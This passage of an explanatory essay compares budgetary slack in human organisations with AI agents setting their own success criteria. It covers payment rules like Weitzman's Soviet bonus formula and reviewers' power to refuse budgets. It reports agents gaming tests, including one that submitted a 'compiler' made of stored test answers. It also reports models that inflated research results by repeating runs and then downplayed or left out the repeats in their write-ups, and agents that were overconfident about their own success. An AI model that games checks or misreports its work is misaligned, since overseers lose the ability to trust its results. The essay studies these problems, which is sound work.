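A program that passes 98 percent of the visible tests and 53 percent of the held-out ones has a gap of 45 percentage points. Claude Code's average gaps were roughly 43 to 48 points. All the models scored close to perfect on the visible tests, so it was almost impossible to tell from those tests alone which programs worked.

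The gap also grew with the size of the program. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those above 25,000, where a program passed every visible test and failed every held-out one. As a program grows, the number of feature combinations rises faster than the number of features, so a list that goes feature by feature covers a smaller share of what can go wrong. However, size explains only about a fifth of the variation in the gap.

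SpecBench measures what happens when an agent works towards an incomplete list of criteria. The benchmark's designers wrote the visible tests that make up this list, so SpecBench doesn't measure how well agents set their own criteria. But an agent's own list is likely to be incomplete in the same way. For example, the three criteria for the import tool each cover a single feature.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. They reason that the specification already requires the features to work together, so a program that complied with it would pass both sets. The term describes the result fairly, but it goes too far if it implies a motive, because an agent that tries to make the features work together and fails will also show a gap. The weaker models had larger gaps, which fits failed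 attempts better than intentional cheating, and features that didn't work together were a more common problem than deliberate exploits.

A few programs cannot be explained as honest mistakes. One agent submitted a "compiler" consisting of 2,900 lines of stored answers to the visible tests. A real compiler translates programs into a form that a computer can run, but this one only matched the test examples to their stored answers.

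### Do agents know how well they will do?

Proposers can only build slack into a target if they know roughly what they can achieve. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested whether AI agents know this about themselves. They asked three models for the probability that an agent built on the same model would succeed at 100 difficult programming tasks. They asked before, during and after the work, each time using a separate copy of the model that could read the files but not run the code.

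GPT-5.2-Codex gave an average success probability of 73 percent when asked to judge the finished work, but the actual success rate was 35 percent. Gemini 3 Pro's average was 77 percent, compared with an actual rate of 22 percent, and Claude Opus 4.5's was 61 percent, compared with 27 percent. Gemini's forecasts before the work averaged 99 percent.

The forecasts were also poor predictors of which tasks would fail. A standard measure is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The models scored between 0.51 and 0.58 when they made their forecasts after the work, and slightly higher when they made them before it. Seeing plausible finished code may have made them more confident, but with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance.

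A user who knew GPT-5.2-Codex's track record could scale its forecasts down and get the average about right. But the corrected forecasts would be close to 35 percent for nearly every task, so they wouldn't help the user decide which work to check. When the researchers told the models to look for bugs before answering, overconfidence fell by up to 15 points but remained large.

These models are about a year old. Newer ones succeed at more tasks, but overconfidence persists. *EmbodiedMonitor* (November 2026) examined eight models controlling agents that act in a physical or simulated environment. Before starting, the models generally predicted near-complete success. Unlike the programming agents' estimates, theirs became more accurate by the end of the task, but still tended to overstate how much they had completed.

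None of this shows whether a high forecast is sincere. A model might have learned to sound confident because people like confident answers. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) describes an experiment in which overconfidence could lose a model money. The researchers offered each model a series of nine contracts to solve programming problems, and the model could decline any of them. Each success earned $1 and each failure cost $1. The researchers chose problems so that the model could solve about half, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average.

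All the models overestimated their chances, and many accepted too many contracts. Their decisions were roughly sensible given the probabilities they stated, so they seem to have acted on their forecasts even when this lost them money. Some learned from experience. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the offers, the right proportion, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed. The money was imaginary, but sincere errors in the models' forecasts would explain this pattern much more easily than bluffing would.

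The contract experiment resembles participative budgeting in that the model has an estimate of its own ability and faces a reward that depends on the result. But the model can't influence the target, because it can refuse a contract but can't propose an easier one. A version closer to the accounting experiments would let the model propose a target number of successes on the nine problems and pay it $1 for each success above that target. The researchers would also ask the model for a forecast that had no effect on its target or pay. A model that forecast six successes and proposed a target of four would have built in slack of two.

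Such an experiment would also need to record the real success rate. If the model in this example could solve only four problems, its slack and its overconfidence would cancel out, and a superior who looked only at the results would conclude that its target was accurate and honest.

Agents can also mislead when they report their results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a better method for training AI models. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. Their methods were compared with one that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, and Sol's brought 15 percent of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training.

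Both models' write-ups were more favorable. The models had repeated almost identical training runs, whose scores vary by chance, and benefited from the lucky ones. For instance, if identical runs score 50 on average with a standard deviation of 1, the best of ten will average about 51.5 even though nothing has improved. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

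In the transcripts, both models recognised that the repeats would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described them as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved version of the model in training). Owen and Bye think this is probably reward hacking, but leave open how far it reflects intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. It is more like making a result look better afterwards, as Jensen's equipment managers did with their unfinished machines, than like proposing an easy budget.

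### How much of the weakness is strategic?

Probably only a small part of the weakness observed so far is strategic, meaning that an agent aimed lower than it expected to reach. Researchers who looked for the causes of inadequate tests mostly found that the agent lacked information. Hedging accounted for about a tenth of the leading agent's cases, and some of it may not have been deliberate. Bhandari and colleagues also searched 2,300 successful attempts for cheating, such as editing the benchmark's tests or copying its solution, and found 17 cases, or 0.7 percent. Such cheating is different from writing lenient criteria, but the result doesn't suggest that these agents routinely looked for dishonest ways to succeed.

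The forecasts also suggest that the agents were sincere. Someone who wants an easy target has a reason to play down what they can do, as the vice president at the beverage company did. The agents in these studies instead claimed too much before they started work, including when this left them worse off. Their high forecasts for finished work are weaker evidence of sincerity, because an agent that wants its work accepted would have a reason to exaggerate at that point.

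However, most of these studies gave the agents little reason to be lenient. The benchmark's tests decided whether an agent had succeeded, so writing an easy test gained it nothing and could hide a mistake that would make it fail. The studies therefore can't show what agents do when their own criteria decide whether they have succeeded, as can happen in Codex's goal mode. Epoch AI's test came closer to that situation because the models chose which results to present and how to describe them, and both knowingly did something misleading. Two models on one task are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they are reason enough not to assume that every weak criterion is an honest mistake.

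The strategic share could also rise as agents improve. An agent that wrongly expects to succeed at nearly everything can't easily set a target just below its real ability. If it knew its limits better, its forecasts would be more useful, but it would also have the private information that a subordinate needs to build slack into a target.

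## Can a payment rule make an honest target the best choice?

A payment rule can make honesty the best choice if the superior decides what to measure and the subordinate can judge the likely result. Jensen's linear pay, which leaves the target out of the formula, solves only part of the problem. A salesperson who earns $10 for every unit sold has no reason to forecast 85 units when they expect to sell 100. But they also have no reason to forecast carefully, and operations needs the forecast to decide how many units to make.

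From 1971 the Soviet Union used a bonus formula for state enterprises that depended on both the target a manager chose and the result. The economist Martin Weitzman analysed it in *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976) and argued that planners can't just abolish targets, because factories depend on one another. A shortage of parts can be a disaster for the factory waiting for them, while unexpected extra parts are practically worthless.

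### How the formula works

Head office first announces a tentative target *t*₀, the bonus *B*₀ for meeting it, and three rates, α, β and γ. The manager then chooses a target *t*, which can be higher or lower than the tentative one. This choice determines the planned bonus, *B*\*:

*B*\* = *B*₀ + β(*t* − *t*₀).

At the end of the period, head office compares the actual output *y* with the chosen target and adjusts the bonus:

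bonus = *B*\* + α(*y* − *t*) if *y* is at least *t*, and bonus = *B*\* − γ(*t* − *y*) if *y* is below *t*.

The manager earns β for each additional unit they promise and α for each unit they produce beyond the promise, and loses γ for each promised unit they don't produce. The formula makes an honest target the manager's best choice only if 0 < α < β < γ. The Soviet rules set α at least 30 percent below β, and γ at least 30 percent above it.

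Suppose a salesperson knows they will sell exactly 100 units. The tentative target is 80, the bonus for meeting it is $50, and the rates are α = $0.70, β = $1 and γ = $1.30.

| Chosen target | Planned bonus | Adjustment for selling 100 | Bonus paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | $50 | +$14 | $64 |
| 90 | $60 | +$7 | $67 |
| 100 | $70 | $0 | $70 |
| 110 | $80 | −$13 | $67 |

The honest target pays the most whenever 0 < α < β < γ. Below 100, raising the target by one unit adds β to the planned bonus but loses the α paid for a surplus unit, for a net gain of β − α, or 30 cents. Above 100, each further unit adds β but creates a shortfall that costs γ, for a net loss of γ − β, also 30 cents. Selling more raises the bonus whatever the target, because α is positive.

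Rearranging the formula makes its logic clearer:

bonus = *B*₀ + β(*y* − *t*₀) − penalty,

where the penalty is (β − α)(*y* − *t*) if output reaches the target and (γ − β)(*t* − *y*) if it doesn't. The first part is Jensen's linear pay, with a fixed amount plus a constant rate per unit of output. The penalty is a fine for being wrong about the output, in either direction. Weitzman's rule therefore amounts to linear pay with a charge for bad forecasts.

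### What happens when the result is uncertain

Few salespeople know exactly what they will sell. When they are unsure, raising the target by one unit gains them β − α if sales turn out to reach the target, and loses them γ − β if sales fall short. Let *p* be the probability of reaching the target. A salesperson who wants the highest average bonus should keep raising the target until the expected gain equals the expected loss:

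*p*(β − α) = (1 − *p*)(γ − β), which gives *p* = (γ − β)/(γ − α).

With the rates above, *p* is 0.3/0.6, or one half. The salesperson picks the median of their own forecast, the figure they think they have an even chance of reaching. If the firm raises γ to $2.20, *p* becomes 1.2/1.5, or 0.8. A salesperson whose sales follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10 would then choose a target of about 92. A firm that wants targets as reliable as those Merchant and Manzoni found can therefore ask for them openly through the rates it sets and let the subordinate work out the number.

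Statisticians call this rule a proper scoring rule for a quantile. A quantile is the value that a result will fall below with a given probability. A proper scoring rule is a formula for scoring forecasts that gives forecasters their best expected score when they state what they really believe. The chosen target affects only the penalty, and the average penalty is lowest at the quantile where *p* has the value above. This is true whatever the salesperson believes, so they can't gain on average by misreporting that quantile.

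An honest target may still differ from the salesperson's average expected sales. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance of selling 80 units and a 20 percent chance that one large customer will bring the total to 180. Average sales are 100, but the median is 80, and under the original rates the salesperson does best by proposing 80. By the accounting definition, this target contains 20 units of slack, even though the salesperson answered truthfully.

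Caution produces a similar gap. For the salesperson who thinks sales of 90 and 110 are equally likely, every target from 90 to 110 gives the same average bonus of $67 under the original rates. But the two possible bonuses are $60 and $74 with a target of 90, $57 and $77 with a target of 100, and $54 and $80 with a target of 110. Someone who dislikes risk will choose 90, because it narrows the range without lowering the average. Weitzman showed more generally that risk-averse managers choose targets they are more likely to meet than the formula for *p* predicts. A head office that doesn't know how cautious they are can't correct for this exactly.

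### Choosing the rates, and the effect on effort

Weitzman recommended that the three rates reflect real costs and benefits. For the beverage company that ran out of stock, β would be the value of a unit of demand that operations knew about in advance, α the lower value of demand that came as a surprise, and γ the cost of making drinks that nobody bought. With these rates, the target that is best for the manager is also best for the firm. But the firm has to estimate all three, and Weitzman found no evidence that Soviet planners had seriously tried.

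So far the salesperson has had no control over the result. Now suppose they can always close a shortfall by working harder, at a personal cost they value at $1.30 per unit. If the penalty γ is $2.20 per unit, the extra work costs them less, so they will do it whenever sales would otherwise fall short. Weitzman showed that the cost of effort then replaces γ in the formula for *p*. The salesperson now proposes 100 instead of 92, and always delivers at least that.

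This helps with planning because operations can rely on the figure. However, the salesperson will work less hard to exceed the target than to reach it, because an extra sale earns only 70 cents. The rule gives honest targets and dependable results, but it can still produce some of the "meeting but not beating" that Anderson and colleagues saw at the retailer. Weitzman's analysis also covers only a single period and leaves out the ratchet effect, which the Soviet scheme weakened by fixing targets and rates for years ahead.

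### Does it work on people?

In the experiment by Chow, Cooper and Waller, participants helped set a budget for a production task under either a truth-inducing or a slack-inducing pay scheme. The superior either had or lacked information about how much they could produce. Slack was significantly lower under the truth-inducing scheme when the superior lacked this information, but there was no significant difference when the superior had it. This fits the theory reasonably well, because a superior who already knows what someone can produce has less need for a scheme that rewards honesty.

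In *Slack in participative budgeting*, Waller (1988) tested the scheme on people with different attitudes to risk. It reduced slack among risk-neutral participants but not among risk-averse ones, much as the example of the two equally likely results suggests. This is a problem for firms because many employees can't easily cope with low pay in a bad year and so have good reason to be cautious.

The best-known use of such a rule in a company was at IBM's Brazilian operations, where Jacob Gonik tied salespeople's bonuses to their own forecasts. As in Weitzman's formula, the pay rate changed once sales passed the salesperson's forecast. Gonik reported in 1978 that the scheme worked well, but he had designed it himself.

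*Salesforce Incentives, Market Information, and Production/Inventory Planning* (Chen, 2005) compared Gonik's scheme with a simpler alternative, a menu of linear contracts. For example, a firm might offer a choice between $600 plus $2 per unit and $300 plus $5 per unit. The two contracts pay the same at 100 units, so a salesperson who expects to sell 120 takes the second and one who expects to sell 80 takes the first. The firm learns about the market from the choice without asking for a forecast. In Chen's model, the firm also had to plan production and couldn't observe effort. The menu gave it a higher profit than Gonik's scheme, so a rule that produces honest forecasts isn't necessarily the most profitable one. Chen thinks the menu did better because Gonik's scheme couldn't draw out different levels of effort in good and bad markets.

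*Designing Incentive Systems for Truthful Forecast Information Sharing Within a Firm* (Scheele, 2017) describes a more recent trial at a large European drug company. The company's product managers tended to forecast too much demand, because high forecasts ensured that they had plenty of stock to sell. Like the salesperson who sets a low target, they gained from an inaccurate number, though theirs was too high.

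In January 2010, the company's sales unit in one country began to include forecast accuracy in product managers' bonuses. Accuracy counted for 6 percent of variable pay, which was 12 percent of salary, so it affected only about 0.7 percent of salary. Even so, the average accuracy of forecasts for consumer products rose from 55.2 percent in the year before the announcement to 62.6 percent in the year after the change, and the share of forecasts that were too high fell from 68.6 to 55.4 percent. For prescription medicines, average accuracy rose only from 71.0 to 72.2 percent, though the government had imposed a price cut that disrupted sales.

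The money alone probably did not do this. In the six months before the change, a project team had also drawn up a formal inventory policy that stressed accurate forecasts. One head of product management told Scheele that the crucial change was having to discuss the results with one's boss. There was no comparison group, so other changes at the company may also have contributed. By itself, an accuracy bonus would reward a manager for turning away sales once they reached the forecast, whereas Weitzman's rule still pays α for each extra unit. The drug company's managers kept a separate bonus for revenue and market share, which presumably limited the temptation to turn sales away.

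Scheele, Thonemann and Slikker (2018) followed up with laboratory experiments in a paper of the same title. One participant forecast demand, another ordered stock, and the forecaster lost money for errors. Participants behaved substantially differently from people who care only about their expected earnings. The researchers therefore built a model that also included an aversion to lying, estimated it from the data, and used it to design penalties that produced nearly truthful forecasts from new participants. According to the University of Cologne, penalising forecasts more heavily for being too high than too low worked best. This suggests that firms shouldn't take penalty rates straight from a formula that assumes people care only about money.

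### What a payment rule can give away

Employees also learn something about their colleagues when their employer introduces an incentive. Cardinaels and Yin (2013), in *Think Twice before Going for Incentives*, studied this with 80 students. Half acted as subordinates, who reported a production cost of up to €20 to a superior. The superior had to pay the reported cost, and the subordinate kept any excess over the real cost.

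For the first eight rounds, every subordinate received a fixed salary of €4. Each superior then saw the average costs that some of the subordinates had reported, and chose whether to keep the fixed salary for a new subordinate or replace it with an incentive contract that paid 0.6 × (20 − reported cost). If a subordinate's real cost is €10, reporting €20 raises their earnings from €4 to €14 under the fixed salary, and from €6 to €10 under the incentive contract. The incentive contract therefore reduces the gain from lying from €10 to €4, but doesn't remove it.

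Of the 40 superiors, 34 chose the incentive contract. Subordinates who received it were more likely to think that others had reported high costs, with an average agreement of 6 out of 7, compared with 4.5 for those on the fixed salary. Subordinates who believed this also overstated their own costs more. The incentive contract reduced overstatement once Cardinaels and Yin controlled for this belief, but without that adjustment there was almost no relation between the two. Subordinates seem to have concluded that everybody overstates costs, and this cancelled much of the benefit of making overstatement less profitable.

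The comparison is fragile because only six subordinates had the fixed salary. The incentive contract was also weaker than Weitzman's, under which an honest report would have paid the most. But the signal is plausible, and it appeared only when superiors could act on what they had seen of other people's reports. A firm would reveal less by introducing such a contract for everyone from the start than by introducing it after an audit.

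In 1973, the economist Theodore Groves described a way to get honest forecasts from subordinates who compete for a shared resource. Suppose head office splits capital between two divisions to maximise their total forecast profit, then pays each manager a share of the sum of their own division's *actual* profit and the other division's *forecast* profit. Manager A's forecast affects A's pay only by changing how head office splits the capital. If A forecasts honestly, head office will choose the split that is best for A's pay, so A can't gain by lying alone, but the two managers could still gain by colluding.

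The two managers can, however, gain by lying together. If each adds $1 million to every profit figure they submit, the best split of the capital stays the same, but each manager's pay is now based on an extra $1 million of fictitious profit from the other division. Weitzman's rule avoids this because each bonus depends only on the manager's own target and output. Such collusion matters for AI agents because several copies of the same model might produce the same inflated forecasts without communicating.

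### Can training reward replace a wage?

Developers can build a payment rule into an AI agent's training, with reward in place of salary. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and an algorithm adjusts it so that behaviour that earned a high reward becomes more likely. The model doesn't have to want the reward the way an employee wants money. If honest targets earn higher rewards, training should make them more common.

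Researchers have already done something close to this with confidence. Suppose a model answers a question and states a probability *q* that the answer is right. Let *c* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

*c* − (*q* − *c*)².

If the model's real chance of being right is π, the average reward is highest when *q* = π, so the reward is a proper scoring rule for confidence. The average reward is then π², so getting more answers right also increases it. The positive α in Weitzman's rule likewise rewards better performance.

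GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts averaged 73 percent, but its success rate was 35 percent. If it stated 73 percent on every task, its average reward under this rule would be about −0.02. Stating 35 percent every time would raise that to about 0.12. A model with the same success rate that correctly predicted which tasks it would solve would average 0.35, so the rule also rewards forecasts that separate likely successes from likely failures.

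In 2025, Damani, Puri and colleagues trained language models with this reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. The models' stated confidence came much closer to their actual accuracy, which didn't fall, and the improvement extended to kinds of questions they hadn't been trained on. Ordinary training, which rewards only right answers, made their stated confidence less reliable. Stangel, Bani-Harouni and colleagues reported similar improvements the same year in *Rewarding Doubt*, using a different proper scoring rule.

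This kind of training can address mistaken beliefs, which a payment rule alone can't. Weitzman's formula gets people to state what they believe, even when they're wrong. A salesperson who sincerely expects to sell 130 units but sells 100 would choose a target of 130 and earn $61 instead of $70. An employee may learn from that over several years, while a model in training can go through thousands of such corrections. This matters because the evidence on agents points more to overconfidence than to deliberate padding. Standard reinforcement learning also aims for the highest average reward, so it gives a model no built-in reason to prefer safe targets the way a cautious employee does.

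Developers could use Weitzman's formula itself to train an agent. Before starting work, the agent would state how many of 100 hidden tests its program will pass, and the formula would calculate a reward from that target and the number of tests passed. But the confidence experiments used questions with known answers, and learning to forecast the results of a day's programming is much harder. Training on such tasks is slow and expensive, and a habit learned on one kind of project may not carry over to another.

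### Do models respond to incentives in a prompt?

A user who can't retrain an agent might try describing a bonus in the prompt. Su (2026) tested this in *Incentive-Responsive Agents* with 60 tasks, such as finding a free slot in several calendars. Each task was run under four conditions, for 240 runs in total. Half of the runs used a neutral prompt. In the other half, the model read that it was in a competition and that "your bonus and continued employment depend on demonstrating success". Half of the runs with each prompt used a small model with one attempt at each task. The rest added checking and a second attempt, and sent the more valuable tasks to a stronger model.

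The small model alone solved 54 of the 60 tasks with the neutral prompt and 52 with the incentive prompt. If wording had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 62 percent of the time. With the extra resources, the model solved every task under both prompts. The experiment can't establish Su's conclusion that the wording does nothing. Three of the four kinds of task were so easy that every run succeeded, leaving only 15 calendar tasks on which wording could have helped.

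More importantly, the prompt offered a bonus for succeeding, which the model was presumably already trying to do. Choosing a target is different, because a model can lower a target at will but can't improve its scheduling that way.

In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) gave models a choice of that kind, with exact payoffs. An agent could answer a question of its own for a reward of 0.35. Or it could forgo that reward and lose *k* to uncover a danger hidden from its partner. The team would then succeed, and the agent would receive a share *s* of a team reward worth 1. A purely selfish agent should help only if *s* − *k* is more than 0.35. If *k* is 0.10, for example, its share must be above 0.45.

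Some models followed this calculation closely. Across nine costs, GPT-5.6 Sol switched to helping at a share within 0.013 of the predicted value on average. It always helped when its share was just above the predicted switching point and never when it was just below. But Claude Fable 5 helped in 97.9 percent of the cases where helping reduced its payoff, even though it correctly identified the better-paying option every time. In their visible explanations, the models that helped at a loss sometimes acknowledged the loss and put their partner's safety first.

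Stated payoffs can therefore change what a model chooses, but the effect depends on the model. Neither experiment had a model propose a target. A direct test would be to explain Weitzman's formula in the prompt, ask the model for a target, and vary γ. A model that responds to the formula should propose lower targets as γ rises. If the targets stay the same, either the payment isn't affecting them or the model can't judge its own abilities well enough to use the formula.

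It may be easier to pay the company behind the agent. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, modelled a client who pays a service provider a share of the value of its output. The provider secretly chooses which language model to use and how much computing to spend. More computing improves the output, but by less and less. Below a minimum share, τ, the provider does no work, because even the first bit of computing costs more than it earns. If only one model is available, the client's best offer is the square root of τ. For instance, if τ is 4 percent, the client should offer 20 percent, and the provider will then deliver 80 percent of the best quality the model can reach. If two models are available, the client may need to offer more to get the provider to use the better one. In simulations, simple learning algorithms playing both sides settled close to these predictions.

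Checking quality is expensive, which weakens any payment rule that depends on it. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies contracts in which the client runs a cheap check first and pays for a thorough one only after certain results. For example, a client who hires an agent to fix software bugs might run a few tests, then decide based on the results whether to run the full set.

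These models concern how hard the provider tries, not the targets it proposes, but a client could combine the two by asking the provider what share of a hidden set of tests its agent will pass, then paying by Weitzman's formula. All three conditions for slack clearly hold for a provider, since it knows its agent's record better than the client does, earns money, and would be proposing the target. The provider therefore resembles the Soviet factory manager much more closely than the agent does.

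### The formula can't choose the measure

All of these rules work only if someone decides in advance what *y* is. Weitzman assumed a single indicator, such as output or profit, and took the factory's mix of products as fixed. A sales target nearly meets these assumptions, but an agent that writes acceptance criteria also proposes what to measure.

For the file-import tool, the measure *y* could be the share of rows that reach the database unchanged. An agent that expects 99.9 percent would earn less by proposing 95 percent, so the formula would remove the slack in that threshold. But it wouldn't fix the missing rule for duplicate customers. Duplicates don't affect *y*, so the agent earns the same whether the tool handles them or not.

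The problem gets worse if the agent also chooses the measure. Suppose the firm applies the original rates to whatever percentage the agent chooses to be judged on, with a tentative target of 80 and a bonus of 50 points. The agent expects that 90 percent of customers will end up with exactly one correct record, and that the tool will open 100 percent of files without crashing. An honest target earns 60 points on the first measure and 70 on the second. The agent therefore does best by choosing the measure that is a poorer guide to whether the tool is any good, even though its forecast is truthful.

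The firm can prevent this by writing the tests itself and asking the agent only to predict its score. That works where the firm already knows what matters, as it does with units sold. But a firm often asks an agent to draft criteria because it hasn't thought of everything the tool should do. The firm could reward the agent for each useful criterion it adds, but then someone else has to judge which ones are useful.

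## Does review by someone else remove the slack?

Review by someone else usually reduces slack but doesn't remove it. In one experiment where the superior had to accept any proposal, subordinates set budgets 82 to 91 percent below the output they could expect. When the superior could refuse, the gap fell to about 40 percent. But reviewers also turn down sound projects, and people who know that a superior will check their figures may feel less obliged to be honest. AI reviewers have similarly caught faults that an agent's own tests missed but also rejected programs that worked.

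### Why the power to refuse may not be enough

*Capital Rationing and Organizational Slack in Capital Budgeting* (Antle and Eppen, 1985) analysed a situation that experimenters still use. A firm is considering a project. The subordinate and the superior both know how much revenue it will bring and how likely each possible cost is, but only the subordinate learns the actual cost. The subordinate asks for a budget, and the superior either funds the project or refuses it. If the superior funds it, the subordinate keeps any money the project doesn't need.

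Suppose a project brings in $8 and its cost is equally likely to be anything from $2 to $8. A subordinate whose cost is $4 asks for $7.90. The superior may well suspect padding, but funding the project earns 10 cents and refusing it earns nothing, so a superior who cares only about money will say yes. Knowing this, the subordinate will ask for almost $8 every time. Rejection authority, the power to refuse a proposed budget, is nearly worthless here because refusing loses the superior money too.

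The superior can do better by committing in advance to a hurdle, the highest cost the firm will fund. Call it *h*, and suppose the firm pays exactly *h* for any project with a reported cost of *h* or less. A subordinate with a higher cost gains nothing by understating it, because *h* wouldn't cover the work. The firm therefore funds a share (*h* − 2)/6 of its projects and earns 8 − *h* on each:

expected profit = (8 − *h*)(*h* − 2)/6.

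The firm's average profit is highest, at $1.50, when *h* is 5. The subordinate then gets an average of 75 cents in slack. But the average project could have earned $3. The other 75 cents is lost because the firm turns down every project that costs between $5 and $8, although all of them would be profitable. With a hurdle of $6, the firm would accept the projects that cost between $5 and $6, but it would pay an extra dollar for each project that costs less than $5, and its average profit would fall to $1.33. A hurdle of $2 would eliminate the slack, but only because the firm would accept no projects.

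Antle and Eppen showed that the firm's best policy typically involves two kinds of waste, leaving slack in some projects and refusing others that were worth doing. Arya, Fellingham and colleagues (2000) added that slack can be useful because it can motivate the manager who receives it.

A hurdle also works only if the superior enforces it. When a subordinate reports a cost of $6, the superior has to refuse, even though accepting would earn the firm $2 of profit. Otherwise other subordinates will learn that the superior accepts costs above the hurdle.

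### What rejection authority did in the laboratory

Real people often refuse a proposal they consider unfair, even when refusing leaves them worse off, so rejection authority could work better in practice than in this model. Schatzberg and Stevens (2008), in *Public and Private Forms of Opportunism within the Organization*, paired 96 business students as producers and managers. The producer proposed a production budget and earned 60 cents a round, plus 5 cents for every unit above that budget. The producer also chose low or high effort, which the manager couldn't see. Low effort cost the producer 5 cents and yielded 6 units on average, while high effort cost 20 cents and yielded 8. The manager earned 20 cents a unit, minus the producer's pay.

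Some managers had to accept the budget. Others could refuse it, in which case both people received 50 cents for the round. Each student played two series of at least ten rounds as a producer.

| | Manager must accept | Manager can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Slack, first series (% of expected output) | 82.1 | 38.3 |
| Slack, second series | 91.4 | 40.1 |
| Low effort, first series (% of rounds) | 67.9 | 69.4 |
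| Low effort, second series | 66.9 | 58.5 |

Slack fell by more than half when managers could reject budgets. The students played both roles and knew what a producer could make, so ignorance doesn't explain the slack that remained. But a manager who rejected a budget received only 50 cents. With low effort, a budget of 4 units earned the manager exactly 50 cents on average, so a manager who cared only about money would accept it, even though it was 33 percent below the expected 6 units. Managers rejected about a third of all budgets and still allowed slightly more slack than that.

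How much a reviewer can demand depends on what happens after they reject a proposal. People who review AI agents should be able to demand more, since asking an agent for another draft takes little time or effort.

Managers who allowed more slack also expected harder work from their producers and, on average, received it. At a budget of 4, choosing high effort reduced the producer's average earnings by 5 cents and raised the manager's by 30 cents. Producers whose managers could reject their budgets made this choice in 36 percent of rounds. As a result, managers could expect 58.8 cents a round instead of the 50 cents predicted under pure self-interest, while producers earned about as much as predicted.

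The evidence that rejection authority itself increased effort is weaker. Low effort fell from 69.4 to 58.5 percent, but a fall that large would occur about 11 percent of the time even if experience had no effect. Producers also chose their effort before they knew whether the manager would accept, so they can only have been responding to how managers usually behaved. Managers couldn't see effort and guessed its level correctly 58.7 percent of the time, less often than if they had guessed "low" in every round.

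Fisher, Frederickson and Peffer (2000) let superiors negotiate budgets with their subordinates instead of only accepting or refusing them. Budgets set by agreement contained less slack than budgets that subordinates set alone. When the talks failed and the superior imposed a budget, subordinates performed worse.

In these experiments the reviewer's own money was at stake, but in a large firm the reviewer is usually another employee. In *The Behavioral Effects of Approval Authority on Budget Reporting*, Abdel-Rahim, Kuang and Lill (2026) therefore had middle managers set the highest cost they would approve for an employee's project, which the owner paid for. Employees reported their costs more honestly than when every budget was approved automatically. The managers also submitted their own budgets. Approving other people's budgets made the managers more honest when everyone took part from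 home, but made no difference when everyone was in a laboratory.

### When a budget becomes a bargain

Some subordinates don't pad their budgets because they would have to lie, whether or not anyone can refuse the request. Rankin, Schwartz and Young (2008), in *The effect of honesty and superior authority on budget proposals*, tested whether they still hold back when a superior reviews the request. They compared two ways of asking for the same money. Suppose a project costs $80 and brings in $200. A subordinate can say it will cost $120, or can offer the superior $80 of the profit without stating the cost. Either way, the superior gets $80 and the subordinate gets $40 of slack, but only the first request is a lie.

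Having to state a cost reduced the slack subordinates took when they had the final say, but made no significant difference when the superior did. Rankin and colleagues suggest, with some supporting evidence, that subordinates who faced a possible refusal saw the budget as a negotiation in which each side looks after itself, rather than as an ethical choice. If so, giving a superior the power to refuse removes some of the honesty that was already limiting slack.

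Douthit and Stevens (2015), in *The Robustness of Honesty Effects on Budget Proposals*, offered another explanation. An honest request gives the whole profit to the superior, so a subordinate who wants a fair split has to exaggerate. The subordinates in Rankin's study could see how much the superior earned, which may have made fairness seem more important than honesty.

Douthit and Stevens ran a similar experiment in which every superior could refuse. Projects brought in 200 experimental dollars and cost anything from 0 to 200. Each condition had 15 subordinates and 15 superiors, who changed partners after each of the 20 rounds. The superior paid the subordinate's salary of 100 out of a starting fund of 100. Only some subordinates knew the size of the fund, so only they could tell that the superior's only earnings came from the project.

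| Subordinate knew the superior's pay | Form of the request | Slack (% of maximum) | Budgets refused (%) | Superior's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Offer of profit | 56.1 | 33.5 | 35.0 |
| Yes | Statement of cost | 48.7 | 22.4 | 44.7 |
| No | Offer of profit | 61.4 | 32.0 | 30.3 |
| No | Statement of cost | 41.1 | 29.0 | 49.1 |

When the superior's pay was private, slack was 20 percentage points lower if the subordinate had to state a cost. When the subordinate knew the superior's pay, slack was only 7 points lower, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance. Few employees know how a particular budget affects their boss's pay, so the private condition is probably closer to conditions in an ordinary firm.

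This result makes it hard to argue that rejection authority always drives out honesty, though it doesn't quite refute Rankin and colleagues. In their experiment the researchers paid the subordinate's salary, while here it came out of the superior's fund, which may have made subordinates more considerate.

Refusals cost both the superior and the subordinate money. The average project could have earned 99.6, but the superior's profit and the subordinate's slack added up to between 79 and 84, so roughly 15 to 20 percent of the available profit was lost.

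In a second experiment, superiors chose the salary themselves and kept the rest of the fund, whose size the subordinates didn't know. Superiors paid about 30 on average. Better-paid subordinates claimed less slack, but the saving was smaller than the extra salary, and superiors would have earned most by paying nothing. Slack still fell when subordinates stated a cost, from 65.6 to 51.3 percent, and the superior's average earnings rose from 101.4 to 113.4. Superiors also seemed to punish suspected lies. They were more likely to refuse a request with a stated cost than one without, when both would give them the same profit.

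A firm can easily apply this by asking employees what they expect to sell, which is a request for a fact, instead of asking them to propose a target, which starts a negotiation.

### Consulted, then overruled

Many superiors trim a budget rather than accept or refuse it. In *Participative Budgeting, Psychological Contracts, and Honesty of Communication*, Krishnan, Marinich and Shields (2013) studied how trimming affects honesty. In each of five rounds, 82 business students learned their production cost, between $2 and $8, and requested a budget from a superior that was really a computer program. The program gave some students whatever they asked for and others $5 regardless of their request. For the rest, it cut each request by between 80 cents and $1.20 without explanation.

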